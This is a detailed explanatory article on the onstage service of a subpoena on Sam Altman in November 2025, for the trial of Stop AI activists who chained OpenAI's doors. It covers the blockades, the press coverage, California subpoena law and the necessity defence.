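# The subpoena served on Sam Altman onstage in San Francisco in November 2025

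## The blockades of OpenAI and why the defendants wanted Altman to testify

On 3 November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, climbed onto a theatre stage to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena, a legal order to testify in court. Three activists awaiting trial for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices wanted him to testify for the defence. A judge cancelled the subpoena that December, and Altman never testified. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the three, who went to jail briefly.

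### Stop AI and the three defendants

The case grew out of protests by Stop AI, a small Bay Area group that uses nonviolent civil disobedience to demand a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. They had met through Pause AI, a larger campaign for a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes Pause AI as saying that the two men split from it because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action.

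In its written proposal, Stop AI argues that nobody should ever build a system smarter than people, because no experiment could show in advance that it will stay safe forever, and because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. (In earlier documents, the group mostly wrote about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which it meant any AI smarter than humans, and predicted that AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence.) The group proposes to win a ban through blockades and ordinary protests, which are meant to draw in 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States. It takes that threshold from research on nonviolent movements. Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to a report in The Register cited in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025).

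Kirchner, 27, had worked as an electrical technician and moved to the Bay Area from Seattle. Reichstadter, 45, was a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics. He told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that he had left two teenage children in Miami to join the fight. He had the longest record of such protests. According to Morgan (2026), he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, and in September 2025 he began a 30-day hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

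Wynd Kaufmyn, the third defendant, was in her late sixties and had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She met the other two at a protest in support of Palestine and started going to Stop AI's meetings. Her political concerns went beyond the risk of extinction. She told Morgan that the AI problem exists because "we have corporations running the world", and she saw her part in Stop AI as anti-establishment work.

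By the time the case neared trial, only Kaufmyn was still a member of Stop AI. Reichstadter had left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, though he kept his ties to the group. Less than three weeks after the subpoena, Stop AI expelled Kirchner, saying he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's funds. He then disappeared and missed a court hearing on 21 November, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

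### The blockades

From the start, the organisers intended the blockades of OpenAI to lead to a trial. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, described the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post published before the blockade of 21 October 2024. Stop AI's members would sit in front of the office gate at 575 Florida Street until the police arrested them, and return after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial, they would argue that they had acted to prevent a greater harm.

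Stop AI's event page for an early trial date, 6 January 2025, says that Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road in front of OpenAI's 3rd Street building on 12 September 2024 and the Florida Street entrance on 24 September and 21 October. The group correctly expected the trial to be postponed. Techdirt gives 20 October 2025 as the first day of a jury trial, with a fourth defendant, Derek Allen. No jury seems to have heard the case then either, since Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. The group's press notice for the 21 November hearing no longer listed Allen as a defendant.

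The best-documented blockade, and the one for which Kaufmyn stood trial, took place on 22 February 2025. Stop AI (2025) had advertised the afternoon as "a legal protest" outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3rd Street. But the group also announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The protest was about the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which his parents and the protesters disputed.

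About 35 people came, according to Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*. Kirchner told them through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the company's doors. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to life, then pushed a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. He and several others, including Kaufmyn, sat down in front of the door.

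OpenAI called 911. According to the trial evidence, as summarised by the San Francisco District Attorney's Office in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. The police warned them that they faced misdemeanour trespassing charges, led people away one at a time, and cut the lock and chain with bolt cutters.

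Accounts differ on how many people the police detained. Golden Gate Xpress counted five protesters at the entrance and three arrests before the bolt cutters came out, and Techdirt names the three in the police van as Reichstadter, Allen and Jacob Freeman. But KQED reports that police also detained Kaufmyn, the District Attorney's Office says officers cited her, and *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, which quotes The Atlantic's reporting, refers to Kirchner's February arrest. That makes five people in total, so police probably dealt with Kaufmyn and Kirchner separately from the three in the van.

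The blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, KQED reports. According to both KQED and the prosecutors, the chain was on the doors, not on the people. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) instead describes members chaining themselves to the doors to keep employees from getting to work. On a Saturday, the chain can have kept out few employees, if any. The blockade did almost nothing to slow OpenAI down, but it succeeded in getting members arrested in front of reporters.

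Kaufmyn went to trial on four misdemeanours, lesser crimes that California punishes with a fine or usually no more than a year in county jail:

- interfering with a business (Penal Code section 602.1(a));
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k));
- unlawful assembly (section 407);
- refusing to disperse at a riot (section 409).

Section 409 applies to unlawful assemblies as well as riots, so the last charge does not mean anyone rioted. KQED reports that all three defendants face trespassing and other charges over their repeated protests.

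### Why they wanted a trial, and Altman in it

The three defendants, who had chained a door shut in front of cameras, readily admitted blocking OpenAI's business, KQED reports. They said they were taking the charges to court to raise awareness of their cause rather than to prove their innocence. A plea deal or a fine would have ended the case with little publicity.

The defendants had a necessity defence, the argument that breaking the law was justified because it was done to prevent a greater harm. Ellen hoped that winning on it might leave the group free to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content", but one jury's acquittal does not bind the next court. Members of Stop AI also disagreed somewhat about what the harm was and how soon it would come. Ellen thought the idea of AGI arriving within a year made "no sense", and wanted the defence to cover harms that AI was already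 doing. Kaufmyn, speaking outside the courthouse in November 2025, said there was a "credible risk of human extinction" within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that," she said, and asked her listeners what they would do.

Altman's testimony was supposed to make that belief look reasonable. Reichstadter told KQED that the subpoena called him to testify "to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her attorney had subpoenaed Altman for evidence to support the necessity defence, and that if the court allowed that defence it would be "more than appropriate" to put him on the stand. When Ellen's 2024 post put the chance of extinction from AGI above 99%, one reader replied that such claims would get the group dismissed as cranks. The head of OpenAI would be harder to dismiss. But Reichstadter and Kaufmyn wanted slightly different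 things from him. Whether Altman knew of a danger is a question about his own conduct, and he was not on trial. The defence needed him to help show that the danger was real and close.

Stop AI gave a different reason in a post on X on the night of the subpoena. *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025) quotes the post, which said the trial would be the first in history at which "a jury of normal people" faced the question of extinction from AI. This argument is more democratic than legal. The group often cited polls in which most Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence, and a trial would have let twelve members of the public hear the case at length, with the technology's most prominent builder as a witness. But a jury decides whether a defendant committed the crimes charged, and it would consider the extinction question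 only if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

The defendants also openly wanted publicity. Kirchner told The Daily Beast, for *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage*, that he hoped blocking the door would "get some traction" for the idea that nobody should build something more intelligent than humans. Reichstadter said that the blockades had drawn attention around the world. Kaufmyn, facing up to a year in jail, said that she was "just focused on getting the message out". Calling Altman as a witness could bring publicity even if he said nothing useful in court or never appeared. The Public Defender's Office said only that he was a potential witness in a pending criminal case.

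### What Altman had said

The defendants thought Altman had already admitted the danger of AI. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) quoted two of his remarks about the end of the world, and Kaufmyn cited one of them, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us", as a reason for blocking the doors.

That quotation is genuine and comes from a January 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023) gives a machine transcript. An audience member asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. He answered that the best case was "so unbelievably good" that he found it hard to imagine. He described systems that discover more in a year than humanity had in 70,000, probes launched across the universe, and abundance for everyone. He called the bad case, which he said was important to mention, "lights out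 for all of us". Within days, Fortune used the phrase in the headline of Bove's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT...* (2023).

Altman's next remarks in the interview help the defendants less. He said that he worried more, in the short term, about "an accidental misuse case", and that it was "not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He was dismissive of what he called traditional AI safety thinkers, and thought their picture of AGI revealed more about themselves than they intended. He also said that it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety work and that he wanted to see much more of it, but he held that the progress that made systems more capable had also made them safer. Stop AI would reject that last claim outright. The press release fairly presented the phrase as Altman's worst case, but he gave no probability for it, and the danger he said he could see clearly was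 accidental misuse of a powerful system.

The other remark is blunter but weaker as evidence. According to the press release, Altman once predicted that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies along the way. Its footnote cites a survey of AI researchers, which is not a source for anything Altman said. Ellen, who used the same line against him in 2024, called it his "signature joke".

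Stop AI also collected Altman's remarks on timing, which matter because the defence depends on an emergency. Its proposal quotes him saying in October 2023 that he expected AGI in "less than a decade", and in November 2024 that AGI was what he was excited about for 2025. When asked in the earlier StrictlyVC interview how far off AGI was, he said that the question got harder to answer as AGI got closer, and that he expected a gradual transition.

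In May 2023 Altman signed a written statement more sober than any of these. He joined other heads of AI companies and leading scientists in endorsing a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI describes it in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. The statement included no estimate of how likely extinction was or how soon it might come, and a defence lawyer would have wanted to ask Altman about both under oath.

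## The evening of 3 November 2025 and how it was reported

### On the stage

The time and place of Altman's appearance were public four weeks in advance. On 7 October, Axios (2025) reported that he would speak with Steve Kerr, head coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team, at 7:30 pm at the Sydney Goldstein Theater, 275 Hayes Street. The moderator was Manny Yekutiel, who usually hosts such events at Manny's, his restaurant, bookshop and event space in the Mission District. The theater was much larger. According to City Box Office's *At the Table*, ordinary seats cost $41 to $188, while a $549 VIP ticket included a better seat and a reception with the speakers beforehand. Only the VIP tickets were listed as sold out.

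The local news site SFGATE had two reporters in the "nearly full-house" crowd, and Simon and Council published its first account at 9:30 that night. Mayor Daniel Lurie introduced the speakers. Moments after Altman and Kerr joined Yekutiel onstage, a man left his second-row seat in the front corner of the theatre, which had direct access to the stage. He held out a piece of paper, mentioned "the public defender's office" and said he had a subpoena for Altman. Yekutiel, whose chair was closest, got up and blocked his way. Security officers led the man off while the audience booed him. Yekutiel, who had taken the paper, passed it over Altman's shoulder to a security official, who walked away with it. Altman stayed in his chair and never touched the paper.

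"Wow, getting off to a dramatic start already," Yekutiel said, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Gets Served Subpoena Live Onstage* on the technology site Futurism. In Gazetteer SF's *A table divided*, a commentator who was in the room wrote that Altman looked "bewildered or indignant". Yekutiel went on to ask Kerr how he had last used ChatGPT, and the conversation ran for an hour, according to KTVU's *Warriors coach Steve Kerr, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss leadership, innovation*. Yekutiel told SFGATE afterwards that he had suspected a stunt and had not seen what the paper said.

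### Who sent the investigator

For most of the next day, the public had only Stop AI's word that the subpoena was real. The group wrote on X overnight that "our public defender" had subpoenaed Altman, and SFGATE reported the claim on Tuesday morning. By 5:30 that afternoon, the Public Defender's Office had confirmed to SFGATE that the man worked for it. Valerie Ibarra, a spokesperson, said that an investigator had "lawfully served" Altman. She said the office's investigators had made "several prior attempts" to serve him, at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Her statement included no dates for these attempts and no mention of any attempt at Altman's home or any contact with his lawyers.

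The man who served the subpoena was a city employee working on a criminal defence, but reporters wrote that Stop AI had "claimed responsibility" for the interruption, which made him sound like one of its activists. His office was working for defendants, not for Stop AI, which Reichstadter had already left. California law forbids defendants to serve subpoenas in their own cases, so the three defendants could not have served this one, but almost any other adult could have, including another member of Stop AI.

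Stop AI could fairly say that lawyers for its members had called Altman as a witness. In its post, the group did not say that it had chosen the theatre or known about the plan. The Daily Beast illustrated its story with a photo of the incident from the X account @RemmeltE, which apparently belongs to the Stop AI organiser Remmelt Ellen. But Ellen could have got the photo from anyone in the audience, and SFGATE's reporters thought the investigator had come alone.

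### Why it counted as service

A subpoena does not bind a witness until someone has served it. Under section 1328 of California's Penal Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, the server must deliver a copy "to the witness personally". Orange County Superior Court gives the same instruction for witness subpoenas in criminal cases. The law makes exceptions for children, whose parents or guardians receive the papers, and for police officers, whose superiors can accept them, but not for chief executives.

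The California courts' self-help guide, *Serving court papers*, says that personal service can take place at home, at work "or any place". It advises people to "be creative", for example by sending the server to a gym or coffee shop that the person being served often visits. If that person refuses the papers, the server can leave the papers on the ground in front of them. Simon and Council relied on the courts' guidance when they reported that Altman could have been served without taking the document.

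The guide is general and mostly concerns civil cases, but judges have applied the same rule for decades. Later courts cite *In re Ball*, a 1934 decision of the California Court of Appeal. E. R. Ball, a businessman in jail over a dispute with the railroad commission, argued that nobody had personally served him with its papers. A process server had come within about twelve feet of him and said he had "another one of those things" for him. Ball replied that the man had nothing for him and started to walk away. The server tossed the papers, which landed a few feet from Ball, and Ball left them there. The court sent him back to jail. It held that when two people are within "easy speaking distance", and any reasonable person would see that one is trying to serve the other, walking away does not defeat the service. In a later case, the Court of Appeal held that someone who refuses to accept papers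 by hand cannot complain that the service was improper.

Altman's position was slightly different, because he did not refuse anything. He sat still while somebody else took the paper. The closest precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *Sternbeck v. Buck*, a 1957 decision about a lawsuit over a damaged car. The process server and the defendant's wife gave conflicting accounts of what had happened:

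- The wife testified that the server gave her the papers in the driveway. Her husband was a hundred feet away behind the house, out of sight, building a barn.
- The server testified that he stood about three feet from the husband and told him what the papers were. The husband said to give them to his wife, and the server handed them to her in front of him.

The court ruled that the wife's account did not describe personal service, even though she had given her husband the papers within ten minutes. It added that the server's account, if a trial judge believed it, would support a finding that he had served the husband.

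The events onstage are closer to the server's version. The investigator stood in front of Altman, said aloud that he had a subpoena for him, and gave up the paper in his presence. A lawyer for Altman could still have contested the service. Altman never asked Yekutiel to take the paper for him. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department says that a person need not touch the papers but must know that service is intended, and that the server must leave the papers for them. A security official carried Altman's copy away, and none of the reports say whether he ever got it. These decisions also dealt with other kinds of legal papers, not criminal subpoenas. But the objection is weak, because if a bystander could defeat service by grabbing the paper, anyone with a bodyguard could avoid being served.

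### "For publicity, not process"

On 7 November, users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued about whether the investigator had needed to serve the subpoena onstage. In the thread, *Sam Altman Subpoenaed on Stage* (2025), a user called mediaman wrote that doing so was "for publicity, not process". Mediaman said the subpoena sought records from OpenAI and had nothing to do with Altman himself, so the office could have served any reasonably senior person at the company or used certified mail.

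Mediaman gave no source for the claim about records, and it does not fit what the office said. Ibarra called Altman a potential witness, and Stop AI wrote that the subpoena was for him to appear at the trial. A subpoena for a witness has to go to that witness. (Someone suing a corporation can serve one of its officers, which may be the rule mediaman had in mind.)

Certified mail would not have solved the problem either. Section 1328d, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, lets a party send a criminal subpoena by mail, messenger, email or fax, but this counts as service only once the witness acknowledges receipt and gives their date of birth and a driver's licence or state identity card number. Altman could have avoided service by ignoring a letter or a message sent through OpenAI's portal. Personal service also gave the defence a stronger way to compel him to appear. If he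 had acknowledged a subpoena sent under section 1328d and then stayed away from court, a judge could have punished him for contempt but could not have issued a warrant for his arrest on that ground.

Another user, fusslo, replied to the complaint by quoting Ibarra's statement about the earlier attempts and pointing out that some subpoenas must be served on the named person, not their lawyers. This is enough to reject the "not process" half of the complaint, because the investigators had a legal reason to serve Altman in person and, by the office's account, had first tried less conspicuous ways.

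The "publicity" half is harder to dismiss, because a defence investigator works for the clients' side and these clients openly wanted attention for their cause. That weakens Fusslo's argument that the investigator did not belong to Stop AI and so should have had no desire for headlines. The failed attempts explain why the office looked for Altman away from his company, but not why the investigator approached him in front of an audience instead of at the theatre's entrance or at the reception where VIP ticket holders were due to meet him.

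There may have been practical reasons for serving Altman onstage. The VIP tickets had sold out, at least by the end, and he may have used an entrance closed to the public. A server also has to certify when and where the delivery happened, which is very hard to dispute when a theatre full of people with phones has witnessed it. Investigators had failed to reach Altman through his company, so the stage was a sensible place to serve him, but it was also an excellent place to get noticed. Ibarra's statement is consistent with either motive, or both.

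A third commenter objected on safety grounds, writing that the man had jumped onto the stage uninvited wearing a full backpack, and that such stunts lead to violence from security staff later. The investigator's job would not have been obvious until he spoke, so Yekutiel had reason to step in front of him. KTVU reported that security removed the investigator without incident.

### The coverage

Later reports drew heavily on SFGATE's. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*, Landymore's article for Futurism and The Daily Beast's story all quoted the statement Ibarra gave SFGATE. The three reports opened with different details and made different errors.

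| Outlet | What it led with | What it included about AI risk | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFGATE (Simon and Council) | At first, a man who "claimed to have a subpoena"; later, the office's confirmation | Stop AI's post on X | Kept "apparently" in the headline after the office had confirmed the service |
| Quartz | Altman "will need to appear" as a witness | Stop AI's post | Treated his appearance as certain; placed the interruption during a discussion of wealth; said members were already on trial |
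| Futurism (Landymore) | The surprise of the service during a live talk | Stop AI's post and aims, and Altman's own warnings | Gave the day as Tuesday instead of Monday; said members were already on trial |
| The Daily Beast | The boos, and a billionaire "ambushed" | Stop AI's post and an interview with Kirchner | Said that the man had acted "on behalf of Stop AI" |

Futurism gave the wrong day, which is a harmless mistake. Quartz was more misleading because it said Altman had to appear without adding that a judge could release him. SFGATE, Futurism and The Daily Beast did not mention that possibility either. A judge canceled the subpoena in December, which readers of only the November reports would have had little reason to expect.

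All four outlets quoted Stop AI's accusation that OpenAI was attempting to murder everyone on earth, but they said little about why anyone might believe it. Only The Daily Beast asked a defendant, Kirchner, who said Altman was racing to build a "new most intelligent species on the planet" that could cause human extinction within a few years and that nobody would be able to turn off. The article then moved on to OpenAI's finances and lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health.

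Landymore instead ended with Altman's own warnings about AI, which ranged from job losses and a "fraud crisis" to human extinction. This was the closest any of the four reports came to explaining why the defendants wanted Altman in particular. None of them mentioned the necessity defence, so readers would have struggled to see why a case about a blocked door might need evidence from OpenAI's chief executive.

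After the investigator had gone, Altman talked about the dangers of AI, but none of the four reported it. According to Gazetteer SF, he told the audience that one unusual thing about AI was that it "could go really wrong", and people laughed. He expected "lots of horrible AI in the world" and hoped there would be far more good AI to counteract it. KTVU gave the interruption one short paragraph, which didn't mention Stop AI or the Public Defender's Office. It gave more space to Altman's remarks, including his prediction that in a few decades people would consider AI "a big net good", though not "a pure force for good".

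## The law on compelling Altman's testimony, and how the subpoena was quashed

### The right to compel a witness

Once the investigator had served him, Altman had to go to court unless a judge excused him. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants in "all criminal prosecutions", including misdemeanour cases, the right to "compulsory process for obtaining witnesses" in their favour. Article I, section 15 of California's constitution also lets defendants compel witnesses to attend, and neither provision exempts busy or famous people.

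The US Supreme Court first applied the federal right to state trials in *Washington v. Texas* (1967). Jackie Washington, on trial for murder, wanted to call Charles Fuller, whom a jury had already convicted of the same killing. Fuller would have testified that Washington tried to persuade him to leave and ran off before Fuller fired. Texas law stopped people charged with the same crime from testifying for each other, though they could testify for the prosecution. The Supreme Court overturned Washington's conviction because Texas had arbitrarily barred testimony from a man who had seen the events and whose evidence was material to the defence.

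The right does not extend to every witness a defendant wants to call. In *United States v. Valenzuela-Bernal* (1982), the government had accused a driver of transporting a man who was in the country illegally, and had deported two other passengers before the driver's lawyer could interview them. The Supreme Court ruled against the driver because he had not explained how the two could have helped him. He needed to show plausibly that their testimony would have been favourable and material, meaning that it bore on something the court had to decide and could have affected the outcome, and that it would have added to what the available witnesses could say. Fuller had been at the scene of a shooting, but nobody suggested that Altman had seen the blockade, so his lawyers had an obvious objection.

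No judge had to consider that objection before the subpoena went out. Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 1326*, the district attorney, the public defender, the public defender's investigator or the defendant's own lawyer can sign a criminal subpoena. A court clerk must also give defendants as many blank subpoenas as they need, free of charge. A judge normally examines the need for a witness only after somebody objects, although the subpoena looks like a judge's decision because the standard form, in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 1327*, commands the witness to appear before a named judge on a stated day.

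Section 1326 does not list grounds for quashing a subpoena. A witness can argue that service was improper, that a legal privilege protects the information, that the subpoena is being used to harass him, or that he has no material testimony to give. The defence then has to tell the judge what it expects him to say. California judges can also exclude evidence that would waste time or confuse the jury far more than it would help, and there is little point in compelling a witness whose testimony would be excluded.

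### What the defendants had to prove

Altman could add very little on the charges themselves, since the defendants admitted blocking the doors. Two of the charges cover only interference with a "lawful business", but no law forbade OpenAI to build advanced AI. When Reichstadter told the crowd in February that OpenAI's was "not a legitimate business", he meant that it was dangerous. Altman's testimony could therefore be material only if it supported the necessity defence.

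California judges explain that defence to juries using the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Defendants must prove that they:

1. acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
2. had no adequate legal alternative;
3. did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
4. actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
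5. believed something that a reasonable person would also have believed in the circumstances;
6. did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant must prove necessity by showing that each of the six points is more likely true than not. If even one of the six points lacks substantial evidence, the judge can refuse to instruct the jury on necessity, and the jury then doesn't consider the defence.

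This rule made it much harder to justify calling Altman. Even if he had sworn that OpenAI was probably about to cause human extinction, the jury would not have considered necessity without evidence that the defendants had no legal alternative, so his testimony could not have affected the verdict.

### The blockade of 22 February 2025

The defendants could easily meet parts of the test. They had not helped create the danger they feared, and sitting in front of a closed office on a Saturday endangered almost nobody.

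Kaufmyn could describe her own beliefs, which Altman had no way of knowing. Prosecutors could have accepted that she sincerely feared extinction and still questioned whether she thought chaining the door was necessary to prevent it, since the organisers had wanted arrests, a trial and publicity. The defence could answer that the publicity was meant to prevent the harm by recruiting supporters for a ban. But then the blockade would be one small step in a long campaign, which would make it hard to describe as necessary.

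Altman's testimony could have helped the defence most on whether the danger was real and whether fearing it was reasonable. But he might also have told jurors that he expected AI to do far more good than harm, as he said onstage. The defence would have had to question an unwilling witness without knowing his answers. A reasonable person must also share the defendant's belief that the act was necessary, as well as the fear behind it, and Altman was very unlikely to testify that someone needed to lock his company's doors.

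The defendants had a much weaker case that they faced an emergency. Kaufmyn saw a risk of extinction within one to three years, and Stop AI had announced the protest beforehand. Altman could have told the jury when OpenAI expected to build AGI, perhaps from unpublished information, but even a very near date would not have explained why the group had to act that Saturday.

Reichstadter told reporters in November 2025 that AI companies were pushing humanity towards a cliff and that "no one knows how close that edge is", KQED reported. This is a better argument than naming a date, because if the point of no return comes before any visible harm, people who wait for a conventional emergency will act too late. It is a serious argument about how to deal with catastrophic risks, but it fits the legal test badly. Defendants have to prove that an emergency probably existed, and they cannot do that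 with a witness who says nobody knows the timing.

They also had lawful alternatives. Police had offered to let them continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, and they could lobby politicians or try to persuade a court to intervene. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other companies in November 2026, long after the blockade, to freeze the development of the most advanced AI. A court may not grant the freeze, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue to stop an AI disaster before it happens.

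The law requires a lawful alternative to be "adequate", so the defendants could argue that petitions and placards would not stop OpenAI in time. Altman might have been able to tell the jury whether lawful protest had ever changed the company's plans, or whether anything short of a government order would. But if he had said a government order would work, he would have pointed the jury to politics, which is a lawful alternative.

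### How California courts have treated protesters

The appeal courts had rejected similar arguments before. In *In re Weller* (1985), protesters had trespassed at a plant that made nuclear missiles. Like Stop AI, they feared destruction on an enormous scale, but the court ruled that they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative to trespassing. Justice Clinton White acknowledged that history might judge some civil disobedience to have been necessary, but wrote that in the meantime people who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions".

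In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the court ruled against protesters at an abortion clinic for a different reason, that necessity cannot justify interfering with another person's constitutional rights. Stop AI's case is much closer to *Weller*. *Garziano* would not have settled it, because the objection to blocking OpenAI's door was never that it kept anyone from exercising a constitutional right.

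The necessity defence sometimes succeeds on appeal. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), the court ruled that a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park should have had the chance to argue necessity to a jury. He had evidence that he could not get a bed anywhere else that night. Unlike a blockade meant to change public opinion, sleeping in the park directly met an immediate need.

The most detailed recent ruling is *People v. Hsiung*, which the Court of Appeal for the district that includes San Francisco issued on 30 April 2026 (opinion reproduced at animallaw.info, 2026). Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer who co-founded the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere, organised a protest in 2018 at a Sonoma County egg farm with about 800,000 hens. Several hundred activists took part, and some entered the barns and removed chickens. The following year he supported a similar action at a duck farm. He had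 collected video footage, a vet's opinion and written legal advice, and had complained repeatedly to the authorities, who did nothing.

The trial judge did not let Hsiung argue necessity, mainly because she thought the defence covered only harm to humans. The appeal court upheld her decision without settling whether it also covers harm to animals. The court cited a dictionary definition of an emergency as something unforeseen, and found that there was none because the activists had prepared well in advance, trained volunteers and timed the actions to coincide with an animal-rights conference. It also pointed out that Hsiung could have made a sworn complaint of cruelty to a magistrate, who could then have sent officers to search the farms.

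Stop AI's case was stronger than Hsiung's in two ways. The group feared harm to people, so it did not have to persuade a court to extend the defence to animals, and no California law lets a citizen swear out a complaint about superintelligence. Its position on planning was at least as bad, because Ellen had explained the strategy online in 2024 and the group had already blocked OpenAI's buildings several times.

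Hsiung's supporters thought the court had defined an emergency too narrowly. Christopher Berry, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, told Roemer (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, that an emergency exists when cruelty continues, every lawful option has failed and the police refuse to act. That definition would help activists who fear a slowly approaching catastrophe. But the Supreme Court of California left the ruling in place on 29 July, according to its *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (2026).

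The appeal court reversed two of Hsiung's three convictions. This matters to Stop AI because one of the two was under section 602(k), the business-trespass law that Kaufmyn was also accused of breaking. The court held that the trial judge should have let Hsiung tell the jury he honestly believed necessity made his actions lawful, because such a mistaken belief could mean he lacked the intent the crime requires. The attorney general's office objected that "a belief in necessity is now a defense". By 28 August the state had dropped charges against Hsiung, according to the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026).

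The mistake has to be made in good faith. Hsiung had opinions from a law professor and a former federal prosecutor, but Simpson warned in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that advice from a sympathetic lawyer might count against an activist. Reichstadter had at least claimed a "right of necessity" before he locked the door. In any case, Altman would not have been a useful witness for this argument, because he knew nothing about what the defendants thought the law allowed.

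In a comparable case in 2026, a San Francisco jury tried seven protesters who had helped block the Golden Gate Bridge on 15 April 2024 over the war in Gaza. One of them invoked necessity, and another testified that the government had failed and that "there were no avenues left", Richmondside reported. The jury deadlocked on the most serious charges but convicted all seven of several misdemeanours, including unlawful assembly. Richmondside did not report whether the judge had let jurors consider necessity. Unlike Stop AI, which could not name an event or a date, the protesters could name a specific event they hoped to stop, Israel's planned incursion into Rafah, where about 1.5 million people were sheltering.

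### Could his old remarks, or an expert, have replaced him?

Kaufmyn could tell jurors, without Altman's testimony, that he had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". The hearsay rule generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. But she could say that she had heard the remark and that it had influenced her, because jurors would then use it only to judge what she believed and whether that belief was reasonable.

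The rule is an obstacle if the defence wants to use the remark to prove that AI could kill everyone. California makes an exception for a party's own statements when the other side uses them against that party. The parties here were the defendants and the people of California, whom the district attorney represented. Altman was not a party, even though his company was the alleged victim. Elon Musk did not face this obstacle in his 2026 civil suit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, because Altman was a defendant in that case. Altman was also on the witness list, according to Quartz (2026).

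Another exception covers statements so damaging to the speaker that no reasonable person would have made them unless they were true. It applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, and Altman's warnings had not obviously hurt him. The best legal reason to have Altman testify in person was that he could have repeated the warnings under oath, and if he had contradicted them instead, California law would have let the jury treat his earlier words as evidence of the truth.

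An expert could have given the jury much more. Stop AI's members often cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who, according to KQED, has put the chance that AI now in development could "wipe us out" at 20%. A researcher could explain the reasons for such an estimate and answer the prosecutor's questions about it. But a judge can restrict experts too. In Musk's suit, the judge limited what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could tell jurors about catastrophic risks, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

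If the defence could find a good expert on the danger, Altman's lawyers could argue that he would only repeat the expert's evidence. To answer them, the defence needed something that only Altman knew, such as OpenAI's private forecasts or safety concerns. That information might have helped to show that an emergency existed, but it could not show that the defendants' belief was reasonable in February 2025, because the defendants had not known about it. The defence would also have had to give the judge a plausible account of the information before hearing it from Altman.

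### The motion to quash

Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November 2025, Judge Maria E. Evangelista ruled that the trial judge should decide. Waiting made sense because the value of Altman's testimony depended on whether the jury would consider a necessity defense, which was also a question for the trial judge.

Kirchner missed this hearing. KQED, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI locked down its offices the same day because of threats that the authorities believed he had made. The next day, Stop AI said it feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Gazetteer SF reported the following year that nobody in Stop AI had seen him since.

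The lockdown gave Altman reason to worry about appearing in a courtroom at a publicly announced time. But his lawyers had already challenged the subpoena, and no report says that safety concerns influenced the decision to quash it.

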